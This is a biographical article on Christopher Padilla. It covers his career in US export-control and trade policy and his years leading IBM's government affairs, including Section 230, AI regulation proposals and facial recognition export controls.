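# Christopher Padilla: from US trade official to IBM's head of government affairs

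## Trade posts in business and government, up to 2009

Christopher A. Padilla is an American trade policy specialist who has worked for large companies and the US government. According to Brunswick's *Christopher Padilla*, he led government affairs (dealings with lawmakers and regulators) at the computer company IBM for 15 years and is now a senior advisor in the Washington office of Brunswick, which advises companies on public affairs.

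### From company trade offices to the Bush administration

Padilla studied international affairs at Johns Hopkins University and began his career in international marketing and business development at AT&T. In 1990 he moved to Washington, where he spent the next twelve years handling trade questions for AT&T, for Lucent Technologies (the equipment maker that AT&T spun off) and for Eastman Kodak, where he was director of international trade relations. His work already included export controls. Donald Manzullo, a Republican congressman from Illinois, later recalled that as a freshman in early 1993 he asked Padilla, then a young man in the private sector, to explain dual-use technology.

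In its notice of his appointment, the Office of the US Trade Representative, the White House agency that negotiates trade agreements, credited him with a leading role in two business coalitions of that period (USTR 2002). One sought permanent normal trade relations with China. Normal trade relations means the ordinary tariff rates that the United States charges nearly every country. China already had these rates, but the president had to renew them each summer and Congress could vote to overturn the renewal, so companies trading with China faced a small risk each year that tariffs would jump. In 2000 Congress agreed to make the ordinary rates permanent.

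The other coalition wanted Trade Promotion Authority, formerly called Fast Track. Under this arrangement, the president consults Congress while negotiating a trade agreement, and in return Congress votes yes or no on the finished text by a deadline, without amendments. Without that promise, a foreign government has little reason to make its last concessions, since Congress could reopen the deal afterwards. Congress passed the authority in 2002.

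In October of that year Robert Zoellick, then the US Trade Representative, appointed Padilla an assistant trade representative. The job was more political than technical. Padilla ran public outreach, dealt with state and local governments, and worked on the advisory committees through which companies and other groups comment on negotiations. He had sat on several of these committees since 1996. His official biography, the International Trade Administration's *Christopher A. Padilla*, describes him as heavily involved in building support for the US-Australia agreement and for the Central American Free Trade Agreement, which cut tariffs with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. When Zoellick became Deputy Secretary of State in 2005, Padilla went with him as chief of staff and senior advisor, working on China, Latin America, Sudan and international economics.

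### How the government decides on a dual-use license

The Senate confirmed Padilla as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration on 29 September 2006. This made him the second-ranking official in the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006). The bureau controls exports of dual-use items, which are products, software and technology made mainly for civilian use that can also have military uses or help make weapons of mass destruction. The State Department controls exports of weapons themselves.

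Padilla's favorite illustration was the triggered spark gap, a high-speed switch that releases synchronized pulses at very high voltage. Medical devices use it to break up kidney stones, but it can also detonate a nuclear weapon. He brought one to a House hearing on 26 July 2007 and compared it to an oversized spool of thread from his mother's sewing machine, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Exports Controls* (2007).

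His written statement went a little further and called these the device's two principal uses. In *Christopher Padilla Testifies on Export Controls Before House Subcommittee*, Burns (2007), an export lawyer, called this description misleading because spark gaps are also used in flashlamps, pulsed lasers and protective circuits. Burns was right about the engineering, but the correction supports Padilla's larger point, because the more ordinary uses a device has, the less one can learn about a sale from the device alone.

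An export license is government permission to send an item to a given foreign customer. To see whether a sale needs one, the exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which shows which destinations require a license for each item. Most sales don't need a license. In 2005, licenses covered only 1.5 percent, by value, of exports of listed items, according to *Export Controls* (2007), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit office.

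For the rest, the exporter files an application. The bureau sends nearly all applications to the State and Defense Departments and some to the Energy Department. Intelligence agencies review more than 85 percent of applications, mainly for what they know about the customer. Each department has a fixed number of days to respond, and one that misses the deadline is counted as approving. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, which Padilla chaired and which had its own deadline. A 1995 executive order sets an overall limit of 90 days.

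Padilla told the subcommittee that US officials had made about 35 visits to customers in China in the previous year, and that his bureau would refuse a license for certain very sensitive items if it could not carry out an inspection afterwards.

### The July 2007 testimony

In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Christopher A. Padilla*, Padilla (2007) answered "absolutely yes" to the question in the hearing's title, whether export controls were protecting security and facilitating exports. He wrote that the bureau processed 18,941 license applications worth $36 billion in fiscal 2006, the most in over a decade, and took 33 days on average (34 in his spoken testimony), including other departments' reviews. By mid-2007 the average was 29 days, down from 40 in fiscal 2001, although the number of applications had risen 74 percent since then.

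These are good numbers, particularly compared with those of the State Department, whose arms-licensing office had let more than 10,000 applications pile up the previous year. Padilla said he could probably count his own cases older than 120 days on two hands. But his figures measure speed, and would not show whether Commerce was approving the wrong sales. At the same hearing, GAO said that Commerce had efficiency measures only for the first steps of a review, so the efficiency of the whole process was unknown. It also said that neither department had ever systematically assessed whether its controls worked.

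His case for reform started with the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted most exports to the Soviet bloc, whoever the buyer was, and any member of their coordinating committee could veto another member's sale. Officials could judge a sale almost entirely by the buyer's country. By 2007, he argued, the country was a much weaker guide, because terrorists and weapons traffickers operated inside friendly countries and China, neither ally nor adversary, had both civilian and military buyers. He also said that American firms faced more foreign competitors and that the allies no longer agreed on what was dangerous. He had made the same argument two months earlier in a speech, *The Future of Export Controls* (Padilla, 2007), complaining that the rules still sorted buyers by nationality even though the people who posed the worst threats might carry passports from friendly nations.

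He wanted a new system with three features. The first was a focus on the end user, the person or firm that uses the exported item. Trusted customers would need fewer licenses, and the government would publish the names of more suspect customers on its Entity List, which imposes license requirements on particular foreign organizations. The second was quicker and more transparent licensing, since a French exporter might get blanket permission within days for an item that took an American exporter weeks to license. The third was a control list that kept up with technology and with what foreigners were already selling.

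To illustrate this last point, Padilla had brought two thermal cameras of the kind firefighters use. The American one needed a license for export to virtually every country, and his bureau was issuing about 2,500 such licenses a year, more than for any other item. The other came from China, contained French parts, performed slightly better and could be exported anywhere without a US license. He estimated that relaxing the rule for low-end cameras might eliminate the need for 1,500 licenses a year.

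David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, asked a harder question: if a given computer speed was dangerous five years ago, what makes it safe today? The government had repeatedly raised an older limit as chips improved. At the time, the threshold for a license was 0.75 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed adjusted for the machine's design, and Padilla said that in practice it covered supercomputers such as IBM's Blue Gene. He said he was open to other approaches but had not found a better one, which did not really answer Wu's question. One possible answer is that a control only works while the item is scarce, so the limit has to rise once everyone can buy the machine, but this does not show that the machine is safe.

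Checking the customer does not guarantee where a product will end up, even when the buyer is as reputable as a UN agency. In another exchange, Thomas Tancredo, a Colorado Republican, asked about satellite-positioning gear, spectrometers and computers that the United Nations Development Program had sent to a project in North Korea. Padilla could not yet say whether the equipment was American or had needed a license, so the case proves little about his bureau. He accepted that his approach would rely heavily on intelligence about customers, and said licensing officers "would be flying blind" without it.

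### The China rule

The approach was first tried on a large scale in a regulation on exports to China that took effect on 19 June 2007. The Bureau of Industry and Security had published a draft in July 2006, before Padilla arrived, and received 57 comments totaling more than 1,000 pages, many of them hostile. Padilla helped finalize the rule and defended it. The final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007) does four things.

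It restates the policy for items that already needed a license on national security grounds, which is to approve civilian uses and generally deny anything that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to China's military capabilities. The draft had proposed the looser test of a "material contribution," but exporters thought this would cover far too much, and the bureau dropped it.

It then adds a control on end use. Certain items that normally go to China without a license now need one if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that they are for a military purpose. The final rule kept all or part of 31 of the draft's 47 categories, covering about 20 kinds of product, including aircraft engines, lasers, underwater systems and some composite materials.

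Exporters must also obtain a statement about the end user from China's Ministry of Commerce for most licensed sales above $50,000. This statement makes American inspections possible. The bureau raised the threshold from the draft's $5,000 to keep the number of statements at its existing level of 500 to 600 a year.

The fourth element was the Validated End-User program, the reward in a package that otherwise consisted of restrictions. It works like this:

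1. A Chinese customer applies, or an American exporter applies for it, or the US government nominates it. The application names the items wanted and the exact sites where the customer will use them.
2. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments checks whether the customer does only civilian work, has obeyed US export rules and will admit American officials for on-site reviews. It has 30 days once it holds a complete application, though the clock stops while it waits for more information. Approval must be unanimous, according to Crowell's *BIS Issues Final Rule on China Exports*, a law firm's summary.
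3. The bureau publishes the customer's name, sites and permitted items. From then on any US supplier can ship those items to those sites without an individual license. Items controlled for missile technology or crime control stay outside the program.
4. Exporters report on what they ship, and US officials can visit. A customer that breaks the terms can lose the status. One whose application fails is no worse off than before and can still receive goods under ordinary licenses.

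A sharp objection to the whole rule came from within the Republican trade establishment. In American Machinist's *China Export Controls Coming To A Head* (2007), a former Under Secretary of Commerce under Ronald Reagan predicted that the regulation would please no exporter and do little for security. The column is unsigned, but the description fits Paul Freedenberg, who held that post according to AMT's *Paul Freedenberg*. He was vice president for government relations at AMT, the association of American machine-tool makers, when he attacked the draft in the same magazine that January, in *Regulatory Symbolism in the "China Catch-All" Proposal* (2007). His job gave him an interest in the matter, though he also had a decent argument.

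The argument was that the United States would be acting alone. The rule drew on a 2003 understanding among the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, that they would restrict dual-use sales to the militaries of countries under an arms embargo. The Europeans refused to apply this to China, and Japan agreed in principle but would not publish rules of its own. On this argument, a Chinese factory that could not get an American machine would buy a European one. Worse, buyers would hear that American goods had become harder to get and, without checking the details, would move even their permitted orders elsewhere. The column is dated 22 June, three days after the rule took effect, but it describes the rule as forthcoming, so it does not take account of the final concessions.

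The Bureau of Industry and Security replied to similar comments in the rule. It said that some other Wassenaar members were considering such controls, and that the United States had military interests in the Asia-Pacific region that its partners did not share. The bureau had also reviewed every category for military usefulness, foreign availability and the volume of US trade, and had dropped items that were easy to find elsewhere and had limited military value. It expected the new control to require licenses for only about $5 million of goods a year, at a cost of $500,000 on a very high estimate. It thought the Validated End-User program might save exporters several million dollars.

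That mostly answers the complaint about cost, unless buyers really were scared off. The reply on alternative suppliers is weaker. When the bureau judged foreign availability, it gave more weight to what China could make itself than to what it could buy from other Wassenaar countries, and Freedenberg was worried about European sellers. A control on $5 million of goods may still matter if those goods are the right ones, but neither side offered evidence that they were.

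### What became of the Validated End-User program

In October 2007 the bureau approved the program's first five customers: Applied Materials China, a Boeing Hexcel joint venture, National Semiconductor, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Together they had imported $54.3 million of US goods under license in 2006, according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Announces Approval of Five Chinese Companies for VEU Program* (2007). China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" at the lack of consultation, according to ExportLawBlog's *We Read People's Daily Online So You Don't Have To*. The United States later opened the program to Indian companies, and added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020.

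The program was meant to spare harmless civilian buyers some paperwork. After October 2022, when Washington imposed sweeping license requirements on chipmaking equipment for China, it became a way to exempt companies from one of the strictest US export controls. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK hynix had large factories in China. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the bureau first gave them a waiver and then extended it in 2023 by widening their Validated End-User listings.

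The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published at the end of August and effective 31 December, ended validated end-user status for Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese units. It also removed a plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought but that was still listed under Intel's name. The bureau, which by then was calling the program a loophole, expected the change to bring 1,000 more license applications a year. In 2007 Padilla had hoped the program would save several hundred. The notice contains no finding that any of the factories had misused equipment, which suggests that the bureau was again giving more weight to the country than to the customer.

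### The Colombia agreement

President Bush nominated Padilla as Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade in September 2007, and the Senate confirmed him on 19 December. He led the International Trade Administration, an agency of more than 2,000 people that promotes US exports and administers the laws against unfairly priced imports. In March 2008 Bush also appointed him to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. He put much of his public effort into an unpopular free trade agreement with Colombia that the two governments had signed but Congress had not approved.

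Padilla used a bag of groceries to argue for the trade agreement with Colombia. He did this in Tampa in November 2007, while still acting in the post, in a speech published as *Strengthening America's Security and Prosperity* (2007), and again for the Washington press in the White House's *Press Briefing by Ambassador John Veroneau, Deputy U.S. Trade Representative* (2008). He took out a can of Colombian coffee, which entered the United States duty-free, and an American soda, which faced a 20 percent tariff in Colombia. Colombian flowers and carrots also entered duty-free, while Colombia charged up to 15 percent on the American fertilizer that helped the flowers grow and 10 percent on a tractor from Illinois. The paper bag faced a tariff too. He asked listeners to remember three numbers: 92 percent of Colombian imports came in free, they had done so for 16 years, and 365 members of Congress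 had voted to keep it that way. A coupon at the bottom of the bag represented the agreement, which would cancel the Colombian tariffs.

This economic argument is effective and largely right about who stood to gain new access, but it answered an objection that few opponents were pressing. They were concerned about the murder of Colombian trade unionists, and Padilla's case on that issue was weaker. He said that killings of union members had fallen by two-thirds in six years, that the rate of violence against union leaders was now below the general crime rate, and that Colombia had been dangerous for schoolteachers and bricklayers too. The fall was significant, but the comparison with ordinary crime didn't address the complaint that people were being killed for organizing and that their killers went free. He argued more persuasively that voting the agreement down would not bring any of the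 killers to justice.

By spring the dispute had moved from Colombia to procedure. At the March briefing Veroneau explained that under Trade Promotion Authority, the House has 60 days to act on an agreement after the president submits it, and the Senate has another 30. The administration had no understanding with the Democratic leadership about when to submit the agreement, but decided to go ahead. *The U.S.-Colombia Free Trade Agreement* (Villarreal, 2008) records that the bill went to Congress on 8 April 2008. Two days later Speaker Nancy Pelosi moved to change the rules so that the deadline would not apply. Padilla's superior, Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez, protested that Democrats were changing the rules "in the middle of the game" (*Gutierrez Remarks at the Administration Press Conference*, 2008).

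The guaranteed vote that Padilla had lobbied for while working in business depended on House rules, which the House can rewrite. The Colombia agreement was still awaiting approval when the Bush administration left office in January 2009. Congress did not approve it until 2011, by which time Padilla was at IBM.

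## Running IBM's government affairs, 2009 to 2019

In 2010 Padilla was still working on the Colombia agreement, now as a lobbyist for IBM. He had joined the company on 31 March 2009, replacing Christopher Caine, who was leaving to start his own firm. The Democrats had just taken the White House. According to Roll Call's *IBM Hires Ex-Bush Aide for Lobbying* (2009), recruiters saw the choice of a Republican as a sign that companies could not find enough Democrats to lobby for them. IBM declined to discuss whether politics played a part.

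### The scope of the post

Padilla's job included managing IBM's lobbyists, in more than 30 countries according to IBM's job description and eventually in 36 according to Brunswick. He also managed compliance, making sure that IBM obeyed trade rules and sanctions wherever it did business. IBM's Export Regulation Office obtains every US export license the company needs to deliver hardware, software and services in more than 180 countries, according to *Export Compliance Professional*, an IBM job advertisement. The office's staff also review deals that might damage the company's reputation, and lobby on trade regulations.

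Padilla, who had helped run export licensing at the Commerce Department, was now responsible for IBM's license applications and also lobbied his old department. In July 2010 he signed a disclosure form, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2010), listing the trade matters on which he and three others had lobbied that quarter. Besides Colombia, they included sanctions on Iran, encryption rules and the computer-speed limit he had defended before Congress in 2007. Companies disclose the subjects of their lobbying on this form but not their positions, so it doesn't show what IBM wanted. The form also lists him under patents, research tax credits, health care and visas for skilled workers.

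His main trade cause in the following years was the movement of data across borders. IBM had become more of a services company than a hardware maker. In October 2015 Padilla told International Business Times that IBM employees in Missouri, Iowa and Louisiana were working with clients across Asia, which made data transmission more important to the company than tariffs on hardware. A tariff only raises the price of a sale, but if a government requires a bank to keep its records on servers inside the country, a technician in Iowa may not be able to serve that bank at all.

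The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, limited such rules. In January 2016 Padilla told the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies the effects of trade agreements, that the agreement's guarantees on data might prove to be its most important new provisions. He wanted later agreements to apply them to financial services too. In support, he cited a statistic that nearly 60 percent of US services exports were "digitally deliverable". That figure is an upper limit, because it counts all services that could be delivered over the internet, whether or not they were. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2017, before Congress had voted on it.

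### Lobbying without donations

IBM does not give money to candidates or parties, and it has no political action committee, a fund that American companies use to collect donations from employees and pass them to politicians. *IBM Doesn't Donate to Politicians. Other Firms Should Take Note* (Sorkin, 2021) traces the policy back more than a century to Thomas J. Watson, who built the modern company. The ban also covers goods, staff time and gifts made through trade associations. Employees can still donate their own money.

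IBM spends heavily on lobbying, including $6.22 million in 2008, the year before Padilla arrived, and around $6 million in 2019. By its own account, it spent between €1.75 million and €2 million in a single year lobbying European Union institutions. IBM also appoints a senior manager in almost every state to speak for the company alongside their regular job. At least once a year, Padilla's department brought these managers to Washington, briefed them, and sent them to see the members of Congress from their home districts, who may find it harder to turn away a large local employer than a lobbyist.

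In April 2013, Padilla's team wanted the House to pass the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), which would have let companies and government agencies share information about cyberattacks and given the companies broad protection from lawsuits. About 200 IBM executives came to Washington for nearly 300 meetings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Some 200 Senior IBM Executives Head to Washington to Ensure CISPA Passes* (2013). Padilla argued that speed was essential during an attack and that companies should be able to deal directly with the National Security Agency, which knew the most about such threats. Civil liberties groups objected that the bill put too few limits on the agency's monitoring of Americans.

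The bill had two co-sponsors before the visit and gained 36 more that week. The House passed it by 288 votes to 127. International Business Times' *Is CISPA the new SOPA?* gives IBM some of the credit for the new co-sponsors. That is plausible, but a vote was coming anyway and Google, Facebook and Apple supported the bill through a trade association, so it is hard to know how much difference the visit made. The White House threatened a veto, and the Senate never took the bill up.

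IBM bans political donations, and its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, conceded to Sorkin that companies with large donation budgets might sometimes get more access, though not enough to matter. Krishna has an interest in saying so, but IBM's former chief executive, Ginni Rometty, regularly took part in discussions at the Trump White House even though the company had donated nothing.

The policy attracted attention in January 2021, when many companies suspended donations after the attack on the US Capitol. Padilla wrote a blog post saying that the moment should be about more than temporarily withholding money. Nelson (2021), in *IBM proposes legislative changes to address companies’ political influence*, lists the four reforms he asked Congress for:

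- specific requirements for the handover between presidents;
- an updated Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees;
- an updated Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which governs who may fill a senior post temporarily;
- stronger ethics laws on what officials must disclose and which investments they must sell.

All four are rules for the government, though Nelson presents them as a response to corporate influence. They would have placed no burden on IBM, because none would have limited what companies give or made them disclose more about it. They were sensible responses to the disorder of that winter's presidential transition.

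In March 2023, IBM signed principles for corporate political responsibility drawn up by a University of Michigan institute. Signatories had a year to adopt a model code on disclosing election spending, adopt a reporting standard that covers lobbying, or stop using company funds in elections. IBM had met the last condition for generations. In a statement carried by Roll Call's *IBM, Pirelli Tire among companies signing political money principles*, Padilla said that people were "rightfully" scrutinizing the part business plays in politics, and he called the principles "an actionable framework". He usually said that IBM engages in "policy, not politics". That distinction holds for elections but doesn't address influence over legislation, on which IBM was spending millions.

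### The argument over Section 230

Until about 2017, Padilla's technology work mostly involved opposing government restrictions on data. He then began asking Congress to regulate companies quite different from IBM.

The law was Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. If someone posts a libel or an illegal advertisement on a website, the victim can sue the person who posted it but generally not the website. A companion clause, the "Good Samaritan" provision, protects websites that take material down. Backpage, a classified advertising site, had relied on Section 230 in court even though a Senate investigation found that it had knowingly edited advertisements for child prostitution to make them look less suspicious. Judges accepted the defense and said that only Congress could change the law.

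In 2017 Padilla wrote to Senators Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal to give IBM's full support to their bill, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act. InsideSources reported that the industry was divided. Oracle and Hewlett-Packard Enterprise, which sell mainly to other businesses, supported the bill, while Google and Facebook, which run large public platforms, opposed it at that point. IBM said the bill would allow action against those who took "insufficient measures" to keep sex-trafficking material off the internet, whereas Portman said it would affect only those who knowingly took part in trafficking. These tests differ because a site can be careless without knowingly taking part. IBM's description was closer to what the company would propose in 2019.

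Padilla made the general case in March 2018 in *With Great Technology Comes Great Responsibility*, an IBM post under his own name. He argued that when Congress wrote the liability shield, the internet had 36 million users and a fragile young industry that needed protection. By 2018 it had more than four billion users, and some of the former start-ups were among the most valuable companies in the world, with more power over opinion than newspapers or television had ever had. Yet they were still almost totally exempt from liability for what happened on their platforms. This is a good argument for reviewing the law but a weaker one for removing the protection, because the shield also covers new forums with a few thousand users, which are as fragile as any site was in 1996.

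He took three positions in the post, and they fared very differently.

President Trump signed the combined House and Senate trafficking bill, which Padilla had supported, on 11 April 2018. IBM later said that it had played a key role in getting the bill passed.

He also supported the Honest Ads Act, which would require online political ads to carry the same disclosures about who paid for them as television, radio and print ads. Senators reintroduced it in 2019 and again in February 2023. The 2023 version went to the Senate's rules committee the day it was introduced, and ProPublica's *S.486* (2023) records no later action.

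His third position was that the renegotiated North American Free Trade Agreement should not include a liability shield like Section 230. He said IBM would tell the US, Canadian and Mexican governments that it opposed one, and wrote that it made no sense to export a legal model that Americans were themselves questioning. The new agreement, the USMCA, still included such a shield in Article 19.17. It was the first in any international agreement, according to the News Media Alliance's *Congress Fails to Remove Section 230 Language from the USMCA*. Speaker Nancy Pelosi tried to have it removed in December 2019 but admitted that she had started too late. US law already gave platforms more protection than the article required, so the practical difficulty was in Canada. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, considered the country's approach incompatible with the article.

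By the time negotiators announced the deal on 1 October 2018, Padilla had stopped objecting, at least in public. Padilla (2018) congratulated them and called the deal "a strong template on digital trade for future agreements". He praised its guarantees on data flows but did not mention the shield, which is in the same chapter. A company can reasonably welcome an agreement while disliking one article, but Padilla was recommending the whole chapter as a model after telling readers in March that exporting the shield was a mistake. When the two aims conflicted, IBM evidently cared more about the free movement of data than about keeping the shield out of trade agreements. The United States included a similar shield in its digital trade agreement with Japan a year later.

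### "Reasonable care" and precision regulation

Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, took the campaign to Brussels in November 2018. She blamed "a few dominant consumer-facing platform companies" for mishandling personal data and asked governments to use "a regulatory scalpel, not a sledgehammer", according to Insurance Journal's *IBM Joins Critics Calling for Regulation of Tech Firms’ Personal Data Use* (2018). During 2019 IBM began calling this idea "precision regulation".

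Ryan Hagemann, a technology policy executive in Padilla's department, used the phrase in July 2019 when he published IBM's proposal for rewriting Section 230. He defined it as laws tailored to hold companies more accountable without becoming too broad or hindering innovation. IBM soon applied the phrase to facial recognition and other AI.

Under Hagemann's proposal, a platform would keep its immunity only if it took "reasonable care" to prevent unlawful uses of its service, for instance by quickly finding and deleting child pornography or offers of illegal drugs. The Good Samaritan clause would not change. The duty would apply only to companies that host material, make it available to the public, and have the technical means, the practical ability and the right to moderate it. A cloud company that stores a bank's records would not be covered, because the public never sees them.

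Techdirt, a technology blog that has long defended Section 230, replied in *IBM's Ridiculous Opportunism*. Its best point is that requiring reasonable care would make it harder for websites to get lawsuits over users' posts dismissed early, as they usually can under Section 230. A website would have to prove in court that its moderation was good enough, and would pay for lawyers even when it won. Cautious sites would therefore delete a lot of lawful material. Hagemann said the standard would be flexible enough for different kinds of business, but that flexibility would also leave companies unsure whether they met it. Nix (2019), in *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook*, likewise expected that companies could face a wave of lawsuits while the courts worked out what the standard meant.

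Techdirt also accused IBM of acting in bad faith. It argued that IBM had no significant services that needed Section 230, so the change would not burden IBM but would burden Google and Microsoft, which were ahead of it in AI. It also argued that platforms anxious to prove reasonable care would buy expensive filters, perhaps ones based on Watson, IBM's disappointing AI system.

The claim that IBM would escape the cost is largely right, and Nix also noted that the proposal meant fewer changes for companies like IBM. The theory about filters is a guess. Techdirt cites no product, plan or sales pitch to support it. The proposal would also have been a strange way to hobble Google, which could afford the moderators and lawyers that a small competitor could not.

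IBM said that illegal material was doing serious harm, especially to children, and that people would stop trusting technology companies that ignored it. These reasons may well have been sincere, but Rometty was open about a commercial one too. Later in 2019, in remarks reported by Verdict, she said that legislators around the world did not understand the difference between consumer companies and those that serve other businesses, and might stop a company from sending its own data across borders. Padilla had been lobbying against such restrictions since the Pacific trade talks. IBM wanted lawmakers who were angry at Facebook to limit their laws to companies like Facebook. This explains the proposal better than a plot to sell filters does, and it also explains Hagemann's care over who would be covered.

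It does not make the proposal wrong. Hagemann had taken the reasonable-care standard from a 2017 paper by Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, and the platforms defending the existing law had far more money at stake than IBM did. But he did not answer the objection about early dismissal, and Congress did not adopt the standard before Padilla left the company.

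## AI bias and facial recognition exports, 2020

On 21 January 2020 IBM asked governments to regulate artificial intelligence, using the approach it had tried with online platforms the year before. Ginni Rometty was to host a panel on AI the next day during the World Economic Forum in Davos, with a White House aide, the head of the OECD and the chief executive of Siemens. According to VentureBeat, IBM also formally launched the IBM Policy Lab, an in-house group that writes policy proposals. Its directors, Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, wrote the AI plan.

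### Five duties for companies

Hagemann and Leclerc distinguished between providers and owners of AI systems. A provider contributes research, tools or programming interfaces. An owner trains, manages or operates the model that a business puts to use. A company can be both. In the paper that IBM published that day, they proposed five duties:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal rules and risk assessments.
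2. Assess every system's potential for harm. A quick look is enough for low-risk systems, but high-risk ones need a detailed, auditable assessment that the company keeps for a minimum period.
3. Disclose what an AI system is for. Companies would not have to reveal source code or trade secrets.
4. Be able to explain any conclusion with significant consequences for a person, and keep records of the data behind it.
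5. Test for bias and security, both before release and afterwards.

All of these become stricter as the risk rises. The risk depends on what the system is for, who uses it, how much of the decision it automates and how heavily the user relies on it.

Suppose a bank buys software that recommends who should get a mortgage, and trains it on its own past loans. The software company is the provider and the bank is the owner. The system is high-risk because a refusal can keep a family from buying a house, and the risk is greater if loan officers accept nearly every recommendation. Both companies therefore need an ethics official and a detailed assessment, whereas a program that sorted the bank's mail would need only a cursory check. The software company tests its product before selling it, and the bank tests it again because the bank's own records may be biased. If the bank used to turn down most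 applicants from black neighborhoods, the software can reproduce that pattern from zip codes, even without data on race. The bank must also tell applicants what the software does, give rejected applicants a reason they can understand, and obey the discrimination laws that already apply to its loan officers.

It is hard to decide what an unbiased result would be. The bank could approve black and white applicants at the same rate, or it could approve everyone whose predicted risk of default is below the same threshold. If past discrimination has left one group with lower incomes and savings, the bank usually can't do both. Hagemann and Leclerc left such definitions to standards bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. That was reasonable for a short policy paper, but a bank would need a definition before it could test anything.

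The paper called for regulation but asked for fairly little new law. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that governments could encourage good testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", by getting companies to follow agreed standards. One possible reward was a safe harbor, which would give some protection from lawsuits to companies that certified they met the standards. They named no regulator to enforce the five duties and no penalty for ignoring them. In 2019 Hagemann had wanted to take legal immunity away from platforms that failed to use reasonable care. He was now suggesting that AI companies, of which IBM was one, get new protection if they used such care.

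The split between providers and owners also suited IBM. It sold mostly to other businesses, so it would often be the provider, while its customers dealt with rejected applicants and discrimination law. The split is fairly reasonable because the bank chooses the loan records and decides how to use the recommendations, but it works only if the provider tells the bank enough about the model to test it properly.

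### Padilla's case for acting early

Padilla defended the proposals in an interview with Bloomberg, calling government regulation of AI "the next frontier in tech policy regulation". He argued that if companies refused all rules or simply waited, governments would be more likely to react to some event with "more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation". *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) gave Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the personal data of millions of Americans without their knowledge, as an example of what IBM hoped to avoid. Padilla didn't think AI had reached that point yet. He added that meeting the standards could become a selling point and perhaps help lower a company's legal liability.

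This argument was meant more for other companies than for the public. Rules were coming, and the industry would find them easier to live with if it helped write them early. Brody and Carville described the aim similarly, as rules stricter than the industry might write itself but milder than governments might impose. Such rules can still be useful, since mortgage applicants are better off with a bias test than without one. But the prediction that governments would wait for a scandal was already doubtful in Europe, where the European Commission was drafting binding requirements for high-risk sectors. The White House, by contrast, had just told federal agencies to avoid burdensome controls. IBM had advised both the Trump administration, since the previous summer, and the European expert group that warned against unnecessarily prescriptive rules.

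Brody and Carville also observed that leading the debate gave IBM a chance to look like a technology leader again after years of lagging. The company had staked its future on AI and cloud services, and its sales had shrunk for five quarters in a row. Padilla was frank about the commercial side in his remarks on selling points and liability. Calling for regulation alone would not have made IBM stand out, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had done so the day before.

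### The exit from facial recognition

IBM took a stricter position on facial recognition than on any other use of AI. At first it wanted disclosure rules for police who used the technology. Then, on 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, chief executive Arvind Krishna told Congress in a letter that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition. He wrote that IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other vendors', for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic rights. He also called for a national dialogue on whether police should use facial recognition.

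Padilla announced "a sunset of facial recognition products" on Twitter the same day. IBM had been working toward the decision for several months, so the murder can't fully explain it. The company said it would keep supporting existing customers but would not "market, sell, or update" the products, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

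There was also evidence that the technology was less accurate for some groups than for others. NIST had recently tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that database searches for a face produced more false matches for African American women than for any other group.

### The request for export controls

That July, Padilla's old bureau at the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should restrict facial recognition exports on human rights grounds. It already restricted some police equipment, such as fingerprint readers, for this reason. But most facial recognition products were not on its control list, so companies could export them to most countries, including China, without a license, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Considering New Export Restrictions on Facial Recognition Devices* (2020). In its notice, the department cited China's use of the technology in Xinjiang,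 where the authorities had detained large numbers of Uighurs and other Muslims.

IBM replied on 11 September, asking the department to concentrate on one-to-many matching, which compares one face with a database of many to identify someone. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single person's stored image to confirm their identity. Padilla told Shepardson (2020), in *IBM says U.S. should adopt new export controls on facial recognition systems*, that a government could use one-to-many matching to pick dissidents out of a crowd, while one-to-one matching unlocks an iPhone or lets a passenger board a plane.

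The distinction matters for accuracy as well as for consent. If a system mistakes one stranger for another once in every 100,000 comparisons, a thief will almost never be able to open a stolen phone. At the same error rate, a search through a million photographs will turn up about ten wrong people. The distinction isn't absolute, however. An airport gate that compares each face with photographs of everyone booked on the flight is running a small one-to-many search, but this is fairly harmless because the database is small and the passengers expect it.

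Padilla linked the request to precision regulation in a statement carried by Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology*. He wanted the strictest limits on the "end uses and end users" that posed the greatest risk of social harm. He had wanted to reform export controls the same way in 2007. He said the Commerce Department could act on the request at once, while IBM's other proposals might need more time and legislation.

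Several of the measures concerned the parts of a system. IBM wanted controls on the high-resolution cameras that collect the images and the algorithms that match them. It also wanted to stop certain foreign governments from getting the large-scale computing components that such a system needs, and to restrict access to online image databases that developers can use to train one-to-many systems, possibly without the consent of the people pictured.

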